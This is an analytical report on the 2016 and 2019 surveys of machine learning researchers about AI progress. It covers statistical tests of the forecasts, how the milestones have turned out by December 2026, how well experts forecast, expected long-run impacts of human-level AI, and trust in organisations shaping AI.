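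Zhang and colleagues write that none of these results held for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the widest vertical gap between the curves. But their table gives a p-value of 0.010 for Putnam on that statistic, which is below 0.05. The statement is correct only after correcting for the 18 milestones tested, and that correction would also remove Putnam from the first list. It would therefore reduce the number of significant milestones from three to two on the first statistic and from one to zero on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.

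The statistics disagree partly because the forecast curves for events expected soon are very steep. The Angry Birds curves were only about two years apart, but the widest gap between them was 48 percentage points. Chance easily produces gaps that large in such small groups, and the p-value was 0.87. The area between the curves is less sensitive to this problem and is probably the better measure here.

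The team then combined the 18 results into a single test, using three formulas. With the Wasserstein distance, two formulas gave p-values of about 0.003 and the third gave 0.066. With the two-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, all three gave p-values well above the limit, from 0.17 to 0.55. The two formulas that found a difference respond strongly to a few very small p-values, while the third gives more weight to weak evidence spread across many milestones. The results therefore fit a large change in a few forecasts better than a general shift towards earlier dates.

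A significant result in these tests means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference could reflect a change in beliefs, but it could also come from different years or different wording. The strongest result, for grouping images, is a reason for caution because people who gave years put that milestone about as far away in 2019 (five years) as in 2016 (4.5 years), so the expected calendar date had moved later.

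### Why the human-level date did not move

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bestseller forecast may reflect progress with transformers, the neural network design behind BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. This is plausible for the bestseller, but the other language milestones show no clear pattern. The dates for transcribing speech and reading aloud moved earlier, while those for translation, phone banking and the history essay moved later. The harder test makes the later dates ambiguous, so they don't refute the explanation, but the largest shift was in mathematics rather than language.

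The changes to the questionnaire alone could explain much of the contrast. The longest period in the fixed-years framing shrank from 50 years to ten for the milestones but grew from 40 years to 50 for human-level machine intelligence. If respondents took the periods as hints, the milestone dates would move earlier and the human-level date, if anything, later. The contrast is also weaker than the count of 13 out of 18 suggests, because most milestones did not move earlier when the team averaged probabilities.

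A few milestones did move in every comparison, but this need not have affected the human-level date. Machines could win a mathematics contest while remaining poor at most paid work, and respondents' milestone dates had almost no relationship with their human-level dates. The hardest milestones also had a lot of room to move earlier, because the 2016 forecasts put them so late. Under the median parameters method, the 2016 respondents put the Putnam competition and the bestseller at about 2059 or 2060, slightly later than the 2058 they gave for machines doing every task. Those dates are inconsistent, because "every task" includes solving mathematics problems and writing novels. In 2019 all the milestones came at least 15 years before human-level machine intelligence, which is more coherent even if nobody had changed their mind about the human-level date of 2060.

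## How the milestone forecasts have turned out

Zhang and colleagues compared the milestone forecasts with events as of 1 January 2022, a little over two years after most of the 2019 respondents had answered. They judged that two milestones from the 2016 survey had been achieved by then, compared with the 3.92 implied by the forecasts, and one from the 2019 survey, compared with 1.65.

The first success came in July 2019, when Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published Pluribus, a program that beat top players at Texas hold 'em. The 2016 respondents had given this an even chance of happening by mid-2021, about two years later than it did. The survey team left poker out of the 2019 questionnaire because Pluribus had already reached the milestone. The second success, which counted for both surveys, came in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat the human benchmark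 on Atari games.

### Why the first check proves little

The implied totals come from a simulation based on each milestone's probability of happening by 1 January 2022, taken from its combined curve. Each run drew "yes" or "no" for every milestone according to those probabilities and counted the yeses. In 95% of the 10,000 runs, the total was between one and seven for the 2016 forecasts and between zero and four for the 2019 forecasts. Both actual counts fall inside these ranges, so Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between forecast and outcome.

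With such small numbers, the test had little chance of showing that the forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Even a count of zero would have been inside the 2019 range, so no result could have shown that the 2019 respondents were too optimistic. Showing that they were too pessimistic would have taken five achievements in about two years. The ranges are probably also too narrow, because the simulation appears to treat the milestones as independent, but one advance in language models could deliver several of them together.

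The total also doesn't show which milestones were met. In 2019, respondents thought the Angry Birds milestone was the most likely to be met by January 2022, but it wasn't. The Atari milestone was met by then, although respondents had given it less than a 25% chance.

The team's strict reading of the milestones kept the count low. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European StarCraft server but did not beat the very best, so the team counted the StarCraft milestone as unmet. The count of two for the 2016 survey is also a minimum, because that survey asked only whether a milestone was feasible, and some may have been feasible without anybody attempting them.

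### Atari

The 2016 respondents gave the Atari milestone a 50% chance of being reached by late 2033. The 2019 respondents put that date in early 2024, which was much closer but still four years too late. DeepMind announced Agent57, which reached the milestone, five or six months after they answered.

Of the 15 people who gave probabilities for Atari in 2019, half put the chance of success within a year at 10% or less, although at least a quarter put it at 60% or more. Among the 21 who gave years, the median was four years for a 50% chance. Most of them did not foresee a result that a leading laboratory in their field was close to publishing. A single case is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

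Even here the verdict depends on some generosity. The milestone covers "all Atari games", while DeepMind tested Agent57 on a standard set of 57.

### Eleven milestones at the end of 2026

More can be judged as of December 2026. The table lists eleven of the 2019 milestones with their forecast dates from the median parameters method. "Not shown" means that the evidence described below falls short of the milestone's wording; machines may still be able to do the task.

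| Milestone | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a serious software flaw | 2022.6 | 2024.8 | Met |
| Fold laundry | 2024.1 | 2026.2 | Not shown |
| Write a college history essay | 2024.3 | 2026.9 | Probably met |
| Win the DEF CON hacking final | 2024.9 | 2027.9 | Cannot be judged |
| Write simple Python code | 2024.9 | 2028.3 | Met |
| Assemble an IKEA chair | 2025.4 | 2028.9 | Not shown |
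| Drive better than the median human | 2026.0 | 2028.8 | Not shown |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2026.5 | 2030.6 | Probably met |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2026.9 | 2031.2 | Not shown |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2028.6 | 2034.1 | Cannot be judged |
| Prove theorems for top journals | 2033.5 | 2044.1 | Not shown |

### Mathematics

The Putnam milestone requires a system to perform as well as the best human entrants. According to the Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), 4,335 students took the exam on 6 December 2025. The top score was 110 out of 120, and the median was 2.

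A company called Axiom tried the same problems on the same day with its program AxiomProver. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that an official proctor handed over each part of the exam after it had begun, and that the program solved eight of the 12 problems within the exam time and the other four over the following days.

Others can check these solutions independently. The program wrote them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and Axiom Math published the files in *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. A reader still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. The timing, however, is the company's own claim.

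Other teams have since obtained similar results, though only after the problems had become public. *LEAP* (2026) reports that its theorem-proving system also solved all 12, and that a third system, Numina-Lean-Agent, had done so. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.6 proved 10 of the 12 using a different proof checker.

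Whether AxiomProver has met the milestone depends on whether the exam's time limit applies. The milestone's wording doesn't mention a limit, although "in the Putnam competition" could imply one. Each problem is worth ten points, so the eight solutions that AxiomProver finished in time would earn 80, well short of the best student's 110. Axiom also lists 185 minutes for the second problem. If that is clock time, the program spent longer on one problem than students had for all six in the first half of the exam. With a few extra days, it beat every student.

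"Probably met" therefore seems fair. If so, machines reached the milestone 34 years before the 2016 respondents' 50% date, almost five years before the 2019 respondents' 50% date, and slightly before the 2019 group's 25% date. The 2019 forecast was wrong, but not absurdly so, since a quarter of all events should arrive before their 25% dates.

The theorem milestone is much harder. A system must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and it must also come up with the theorems. In June 2026 the best model correctly answered six or seven of ten research-level questions in the second round of First Proof, a test of how useful AI is to mathematicians (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). People supplied the questions, so the test did not measure whether the model could come up with theorems itself.

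Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* describes OpenAI's release in October of 722 papers with AI-created solutions to problems from many areas of mathematics. OpenAI warned that the results it had not formally checked could contain errors. Solving 722 problems would be strong evidence for the "routinely" part of the milestone, but the release doesn't show that journals would accept the papers, and refereeing in mathematics often takes a year or more. It also matters who chose the problems. The 50% date of 2044 now looks much too late, even though the milestone as worded has not been shown to be met.

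### Code, software flaws and essays

The Python milestone requires concise, efficient and readable code for simple algorithms such as Quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The system may receive only a description of a sorted list and a few examples of lists being sorted, so the task is less trivial than it sounds today. A model trained on thousands of copies of Quicksort could still pass by reproducing one, though the question was not meant to test recall.

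New problems are better evidence because a system cannot have memorized the answers. In July 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a leading programming contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). It scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300 and solved two problems that no human finalist did. OpenAI sponsored the event, but its system competed in public against people working on the same tasks. Contest judges do not reward readable code, so the contest doesn't exactly match the milestone. Still, a system at this level can surely write a tidy sorting function, and simpler models could do so years earlier, so the 50% date of 2028 was too late.

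The forecast for software flaws, which gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by October 2024, was almost exactly right. That month, Google told the developers of SQLite, a database engine that runs inside most phones and web browsers, about an exploitable flaw found by Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google's security researchers and DeepMind. The developers fixed it the same day, which is outside confirmation that it was real, and Google announced the discovery in November. The flaw was in code not yet released to users, and a strict judge might not call it serious. In 2025, however, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's o3 model had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, which was already in wide use. Even if only the Linux flaw counts, the milestone was met close to the forecast date, though matching the exact month involved some luck.

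The history essay must run to ten pages, earn high grades in a college class and pass plagiarism detectors. The closest good evidence comes from psychology, where Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to their university's online exams. Markers failed to notice 94% of them and on average gave them better grades than real students' work. Those answers were shorter than ten pages, and history essays depend more on accurate sourcing, while language models sometimes invent sources. But models have improved a good deal since then, so the milestone has probably been met.

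The plagiarism condition no longer means what it did in 2019. Detectors then mostly compared an essay with existing texts, a test that newly generated prose passes easily. Universities now also use software that tries to recognise machine writing, so an essay that passes the kind of detector respondents had in mind could still fail today's.

The hacking milestone has a similar problem, because only a win over a human team that makes little use of AI tools counts. In 2016 a program called Mayhem entered the final and finished last. Programs have improved greatly since then, but human competitors now commonly use AI tools too. Beating such a team would be more impressive than the milestone requires but would not count. The 50% date is late 2027, so the milestone could still be met by then, but this condition may make it impossible to judge clearly whether it has been.

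### Songs and novels

The song milestone is the clearest case in which the result depends on the wording. The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026) reports that an AI-generated ballad was number one for three consecutive days in November 2026 on the chart of Melon, a South Korean music service. The ballad doesn't count because the milestone requires the US Top 40, but it would have met a milestone that accepted a hit in any country.

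The American successes fall short in other ways. "Walk My Walk", by Breaking Rust, reached number one in late 2025 on a Billboard chart that ranks only digital sales of country songs. TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart* reports that the act does not claim to have used AI, although analysts and the industry treat it as an AI artist. Xania Monet appeared on gospel and R&B charts with songs that Telisha Jones, a woman in Mississippi, produced using the music generator Suno.

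A stronger candidate appeared in August 2026, when "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, entered the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart. An executive at a company called Treblo then appeared to confirm that the song was AI-generated. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026) treats it as the first of its kind. However, the milestone requires a position of 40 or better, which entering the Hot 100 doesn't establish. The AI system must also have produced the complete song as an audio file, so the song wouldn't qualify if a person sang over it or rebuilt the arrangement.

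Suno alone generates 7 million songs a day, according to a company pitch deck cited in Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026), and so many attempts make a hit more likely. The article also cites a survey by the streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos, in which 97% of listeners could not tell AI music from human music in a blind test. AI songs still make up a small share of what people listen to, so the barrier is probably getting attention rather than sound quality. The machine learning researchers who answered this question had no special knowledge of what makes a song popular. Their date of 2031 is likely to be too late.

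The same applies even more to the bestseller. The *New York Times* list ranks books by sales and does not verify who wrote them. A novelist could let a model write most of a book and not disclose it, so nobody can rule out that the milestone has already been met. A publisher could also sell a poor novel by advertising it as the first by a machine. The 50% date is 2034, which leaves plenty of time for a case in which the model's role is disclosed.

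### Robots and cars

Of the physical tasks, folding laundry has the earliest forecast date, and that date has passed. Respondents gave an even chance that by early 2026 a robot would fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. In 2024, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry from a dryer. Such a demonstration shows that a machine can do the task, but it does not compare the machine's speed with an employee's. A company whose robot had beaten the employee standard would have good reason to publish the times.

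The IKEA chair milestone requires a fully autonomous robot to work from the ordinary instruction manual and beat the median person's time. In 2018, a year before the survey, a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had two robot arms assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, more than half of which was spent planning the movements. This didn't meet the milestone, because the researchers had programmed the order of the steps themselves. Half of the respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of reaching the milestone within ten years at 90% or more. Those who knew of the Singapore robot may have thought the rest would follow quickly.

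The driving milestone is the hardest of the three to judge. A 2025 study by researchers at Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver in four American cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. If that is right, the cars are much safer than human drivers where they operate. But the milestone requires a wide range of driving conditions, and those four cities have mild winters. It also requires more efficient driving, which crash figures don't measure.

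Another problem is that Waymo compares its cars with the average crash rate, which a minority of dangerous drivers pushes up, while the milestone refers to the median driver, who is safer than that average. An 85% reduction is probably large enough to make the cars safer than the median driver anyway. The forecast's 50% date is near the end of 2028, so it could still turn out to be about right.

### Which way the errors lean

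Counting only the milestones that have happened will always make the respondents look too cautious, because at the end of 2026 a milestone forecast for 2034 can only have happened early or not happened yet. Putnam and Python are therefore not enough to conclude that the respondents were far too cautious.

It is fairer to repeat the January 2022 count for all eleven milestones in the table, including those that haven't happened. Interpolating between the published 25%, 50% and 75% dates from the 2019 survey gives an expected total of about four by the end of 2026. Four are met or probably met, which matches the forecast, but the eleven are only about half of the milestones in the questionnaire.

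The curves implied about two successes among the five milestones in mathematics, code and essay writing, but there have been four. They implied slightly more than one among the three physical tasks, and the evidence shows none. If the milestones were independent, the chance of the first result would be about 6% and of the second about 17%. They are not independent, so both results are less surprising than those figures suggest. A stricter judge might reject the Putnam and essay verdicts, which would leave two successes among the five, in line with the forecast.

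The same pattern appears in a separate check of the 2016 forecasts. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) examined all 32 tasks from that survey in February 2023. He judged that AI had moved faster than expected in text generation and coding and more slowly in game playing and robotics. His results support the pattern but aren't fully independent evidence, because many of the milestones are the same.

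Results for games were mixed. The poker and Atari milestones were met early, but Angry Birds was still unmet when Zhang and colleagues published in June 2022. In 2019, half of the respondents who gave probabilities for Angry Birds had put the chance of meeting it within one year at 50% or more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that no large laboratory had been interested enough to try, since university groups with less computing power won the competition in most years. The organisers thought instead that the problem did not suit deep learning. If the first explanation is right, respondents misjudged the laboratories' interest rather than the technology, which is a risk with any forecast of what people will achieve.

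### Does building AI help in forecasting it?

Levermore's scores are the most direct measure of how well these researchers forecast. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 2016 researchers scored 0.19. Levermore estimated that they had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved by then, and he counted ten.

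He also tested how the score would have changed if the researchers had been more or less optimistic. Making every forecast 1.5 times longer or shorter worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks worsened it to 0.31. The researchers had therefore judged the general pace well and had some idea of which tasks would come first.

That second ability looks weaker against a tougher comparison. Ten of 32 is 31%, and a person who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored about 0.21. Nobody could have known the 31% in advance, but the comparison means that the researchers' knowledge of individual tasks improved their score by only about 0.02. Levermore rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability the survey had asked about, which probably made the researchers' score a little worse than it should have been.

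His verdicts are also one person's judgement. He put the true number of achieved tasks between seven and 15, and he describes the work as a quickly written blog post. He scored only the people who gave years. The other half, who gave probabilities, tended to forecast later dates and might have scored differently. For the Top 40 song, their median chance within ten years was 27.5%, compared with 50% for the people who gave years.

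Research on expert forecasting gives little reason to expect much more from machine learning researchers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics over about two decades. Specialists were barely more accurate in their own fields than well-informed outsiders. Those who drew on many sources and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything through one big idea. In later work with amateurs, Tetlock found that some people are reliably good at forecasting, and that practice, frequent updating and teamwork help.

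Machine learning researchers may have an advantage that Tetlock's experts lacked, because they know which methods have stopped improving and which have barely been tried. That knowledge should help with a question about Atari next year, but it is less clear how it helps with questions about a hit song, a robot's price or the whole economy in 2060. Zhang and colleagues warn that their respondents' forecasts are not necessarily accurate.

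In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions. The typical AI expert expected a machine to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, while the typical superforecaster expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups' forecasts were too late, as the GovAI respondents' were for Putnam, but the AI experts were closer. This one result doesn't show which group forecasts better in general.

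Some more recent forecasts have kept up with AI progress. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people to predict 2025 scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Respondents expected systems to close most of the gap with the best human result that year. By May, a model given a total of 32 hours had passed the median human expert on average across five tasks, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). Respondents who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model were generally more optimistic than those who answered before. One-year forecasts can draw on such news, which the 2019 respondents did not have when forecasting ten years ahead.

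The 2019 survey put its milestone questions only to researchers, so it cannot show whether another group would have forecast better or worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that could, with forecasts from computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. Because these groups forecast repeatedly, researchers can score them against the same events and see who changes their mind before the outcome is known. Even a good record there would apply mainly to the next few years. Confidence in the 2060 date depends on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones, and Levermore found no evidence either way.

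## What respondents expected human-level machine intelligence to do to humanity

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether HLMI would be good for people. Respondents assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity "in the long run". In 2019, 373 people answered, including 68 panel members who had answered the same question in 2016. As with the forecasts, the panel read the stricter 2016 definition of HLMI and everyone else read the 2019 one. The table gives the median probability for each outcome.

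| Outcome | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g., rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction) | 5% | 2% |

In both years, the typical respondent thought a good outcome was much more likely than a bad one, but at least half of respondents thought a disaster was possible.

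### Medians and means

The 2019 medians add up to only 75%, although the survey software made each person's answers add up to 100%. This happens because each median is the middle answer for one outcome, and the middle answers for different outcomes can come from different people. An invented group of three shows the effect (all figures are percentages):

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Total |
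|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Second person | 15 | 60 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Third person | 15 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| Median | 15 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 65 |
| Mean | 30 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 100 |

The same example shows why a mean can be well above a median. One worried person's answer of 40% for "extremely bad" raises the group's mean to 15% but leaves the median at 5%, and nobody can answer below 0% to offset it. In the real 2019 data, the median for "extremely bad" was 2% and the mean was 7%, so most people gave very low figures and a minority gave much higher ones. The means for "on balance bad" and "neutral" were 16% and 18%.

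The median of 2% means that at least half of the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 2% or more, and at least half gave it 2% or less. It does not mean that 2% of researchers expect such an outcome. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against the same misreading of the 5% median in its own surveys. The supplement to the 2019 paper describes the result as "2% noting it could lead to human extinction", which invites this misreading.

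The mean of 7% combines the researchers' views with equal weight, while the median better describes a typical researcher. Both figures assume that HLMI will exist, as respondents were asked to do, so they don't estimate the overall chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist could give "extremely bad" a 10% probability and still think the overall danger is small.

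About 41 respondents (11%) put all of their probability on the two good outcomes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could be overconfidence. It would be if these people literally meant that a neutral or bad outcome was impossible, but some may have filled in only the one or two boxes that matched their general view and left the others at zero.

### A single score for the outlook

To compare the two surveys, the team turned each person's five probabilities into one score. They counted "extremely good" as 2, "on balance good" as 1, "neutral" as 0, "on balance bad" as −1 and "extremely bad" as −2, then multiplied each value by its probability and added the results. Scores range from −2, for someone certain of extinction, to 2, for someone certain of flourishing.

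Since means add up, the group's mean score can be calculated directly from the mean probabilities. For 2016, AI Impacts gives means of 27%, 30%, 20%, 14% and 9%, from best to worst:

(2 × 0.27) + (1 × 0.30) + (0 × 0.20) − (1 × 0.14) − (2 × 0.09) = 0.52

This matches the 2016 score that Zhang and colleagues report. For 2019 they report 0.59, about halfway between "neutral" and "on balance good", and they found no significant difference between the years (p = 0.08).

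The paper's main text calls 0.59 the expected value of HLMI's impact, while a caption in the supplement calls it the median of the individual scores. The caption is probably right, because the regression behind the p-value puts the 2019 mean at 0.605. The comparison of 0.59 with 0.52 therefore seems to be between a median and a mean. The two means differ by 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.19, which is a small change at most on a scale four points wide.

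That small rise may not reflect a change of mind. In 2019, respondents who read the human-level definition had a mean score of 0.63, and those who read the high-level definition had a mean of 0.48. Zhang and colleagues combined the two groups because the difference was not significant (p = 0.14), but it is larger than the difference between the survey years. The high-level group, which read the same definition as in 2016, was if anything slightly less optimistic than the full 2016 sample. The 68 people who answered both surveys had a mean of 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019. There is therefore no good evidence that researchers became more hopeful between the surveys.

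The score also depends on a debatable choice of values. It treats an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, as only twice as bad as an "on balance bad" one, though many people would consider it far worse than that. A person who expects either flourishing or extinction, with a 50% chance of each, scores 0, the same as a person who is certain that nothing much will change. With the 2019 means, the group's score would turn negative if "extremely bad" counted as about −11 instead of −2. The positive score therefore shows that respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but not that they thought the possible benefits were worth the risk.

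### The same question in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the question in its own series, with the 2016 definition. There were 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023.

| Survey | Median, extremely good | Median, extremely bad | Mean, extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 5% | 9% |
| 2019 | 20% | 2% | 7% |
| 2022 | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 10% | 5% | 9% |

The median probability for "extremely bad" was 2% in 2019, then returned to 5% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The lower figure may reflect a change in definition rather than a dip in researchers' fears. About four in five respondents in 2019 read a weaker definition, under which machines outperform the median worker at 90% of tasks. That may sound less dangerous than the 2016 definition, under which machines outperform everyone at everything. The median was 5% every time the whole sample read the 2016 definition.

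Still, the gap between 2019 and 2022 is too wide for rounding to 2% or 5% to explain. In 2019, at least half of the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 2% or less. In 2022, 48% gave it 10% or more, although another 25% gave it no chance.

Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome did not change, but the mean rose from 9% to 14%. Much of the increase came from very worried respondents. According to AI Impacts, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance grew from 3% to 9%. The mean fell back to 9% in 2023, when 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The 2023 survey covered more publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the old ones.

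The median probability for "extremely good" also halved, from 20% in 2019 to 10% in 2022, and did not recover in 2023. The 2022 means, from best outcome to worst, were 24%, 26%, 18%, 17% and 14%, which gives a score of 0.29, about half the 2019 score. Respondents in 2022 put 31% on the two bad outcomes together, compared with 23% in both 2016 and 2019. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. That survey covered four different groups of experts and used a less demanding definition, so the similarity to the 2022 result may be a coincidence.

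These changes in outlook do not follow the forecasts of when the technology will arrive. Researchers had become more pessimistic by the summer of 2022, when the forecast date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was still about 2060. By October 2023 that date had moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome had fallen. Researchers evidently did not think an earlier arrival was more dangerous, or else something reassured them at the same time. The 2019 data likewise showed almost no link between a respondent's outlook and their forecast date.

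Many respondents, whether optimistic or pessimistic overall, also saw some chance of the opposite extreme. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

### What "extremely bad" covers

The question mentions human extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. Respondents could also have counted a permanent dictatorship or a collapse of civilisation, so the 2% is not a forecast of extinction. AI Impacts began asking about extinction more directly in 2022, and Grace and colleagues asked again in 2023. Each respondent saw only one version of the new question, but every version included the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human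 species", so none of them isolates extinction.

| Cause given in the question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

Grace and colleagues point out that these medians are close to the 5% for "extremely bad", which suggests that most people had extinction or something comparable in mind when they answered the general question. The means are further apart. In 2023 the mean was 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, but only 9% for all extremely bad outcomes of high-level machine intelligence. These figures could be consistent, because less capable AI could also cause a catastrophe. More likely, people give a danger a higher probability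 when they rate it alone than when they must divide 100% between it and four other outcomes.

The answers about control are harder to defend. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general, but its median was twice as high. After the 2022 survey, AI Impacts thought this could be chance, since different people had answered each version and there were only about 150 per question. The same pattern appeared in 2023, with 1,321 and 661 answers, which makes chance a poor explanation. AI Impacts also suggested that a specific story seems more probable than a vague one because it is easier to picture. If so, the 2019 question, which mentions no cause, may have produced lower figures than a more vivid question would have.

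Policymakers can also learn less from the answers because they don't record what respondents thought would cause a bad outcome. A respondent might fear that people will lose control of the machines, that a government will use them to oppress its citizens, or that terrorists will use them to design a virus. These dangers call for different remedies, but the survey would record all three as the same answer. Researchers do worry about more than loss of control. In 2023, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools.

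The phrase "in the long run" also sets no period. One respondent may have thought of the next 50 years and another of the next thousand. Someone who expected decades of unemployment followed by lasting prosperity could reasonably have answered "extremely good". Adding a 100-year limit in 2023 left the median at 5% and lowered the mean only slightly, so either respondents expected any catastrophe to come fairly soon or they paid little attention to the limit. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists that specified a period and a scale of harm. In that survey, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible does not assign it a probability, so this result cannot be converted into a figure comparable with the 2% or the 5%.

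People are also bad at stating small probabilities. When AI Impacts published the 5% figure from 2016, it said the result was notable but could easily be "misuse of small probabilities". Later evidence supports that caution. Grace and colleagues describe a study by Ezra Karger and co-authors in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events. When Karger's team asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

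Grace and colleagues doubt that such examples would lower AI researchers' answers as drastically, because the respondents who had thought most about the risks gave higher numbers than the rest. But people who already find the risk alarming may be the ones who think about it most.

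## Whom respondents trusted to shape AI in the public interest

Respondents rated how much they trusted different organisations to act in the public's best interests, supposing that each was "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI". The scale ran from 0 ("no trust at all") through 1 ("not too much trust") and 2 ("a fair amount of trust") to 3 ("a great deal of trust").

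Trust researchers usually divide trust into parts, such as whether an organisation is capable, reliable and well-meaning. Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure good will and integrity, so they told respondents to assume the organisation had the power to act. Someone who considers the United Nations (UN) well-meaning but too slow to influence technology should therefore give it a high score. Respondents may not have fully separated good will and integrity from power, especially when rating bodies that had no power over AI in 2019.

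### The ranking

The list contained 21 organizations, and the team showed each respondent five of them at random. The 434 respondents gave 2,288 ratings, slightly more than five each, and the paper does not explain the extra ones. Random selection prevented people from rating only the companies they felt strongly about, but it left most organizations with 99 to 134 ratings. If all 434 respondents had rated every organization, the margins of error in the table would be about half as wide.

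| Body | Mean trust (0 to 3) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations (such as AAAI) | 2.12 | ±0.12 |
| An intergovernmental AI research organisation (similar to CERN) | 2.08 | ±0.12 |
| European Union (EU) | 1.98 | ±0.12 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | ±0.12 |
| UN | 1.74 | ±0.16 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | ±0.16 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | ±0.14 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | ±0.18 |
| Google | 1.35 | ±0.14 |
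| Government of the country where they do research | 1.33 | ±0.16 |
| Apple | 1.05 | ±0.14 |
| US government | 0.94 | ±0.14 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | ±0.12 |
| Military of the country where they do research | 0.83 | ±0.16 |
| US military (researchers in the US only) | 0.73 | ±0.20 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | ±0.12 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | ±0.12 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | ±0.10 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | ±0.10 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | ±0.12 |
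| Chinese military (researchers in the US only) | 0.30 | ±0.16 |

AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society for AI researchers. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, which many countries fund jointly. The Partnership on AI is a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups.

With samples of this size, two bodies' scores usually have to differ by about 0.2 before the gap is unlikely to be chance. OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google are therefore roughly tied. Zhang and colleagues report that respondents trusted the EU significantly more than the UN (p = 0.010), but 21 bodies make 210 pairs, and a few of those would show a gap like that by chance. The larger differences are reliable. The scientific organisations scored 0.6 above the best-rated company, which scored 0.9 above Facebook.

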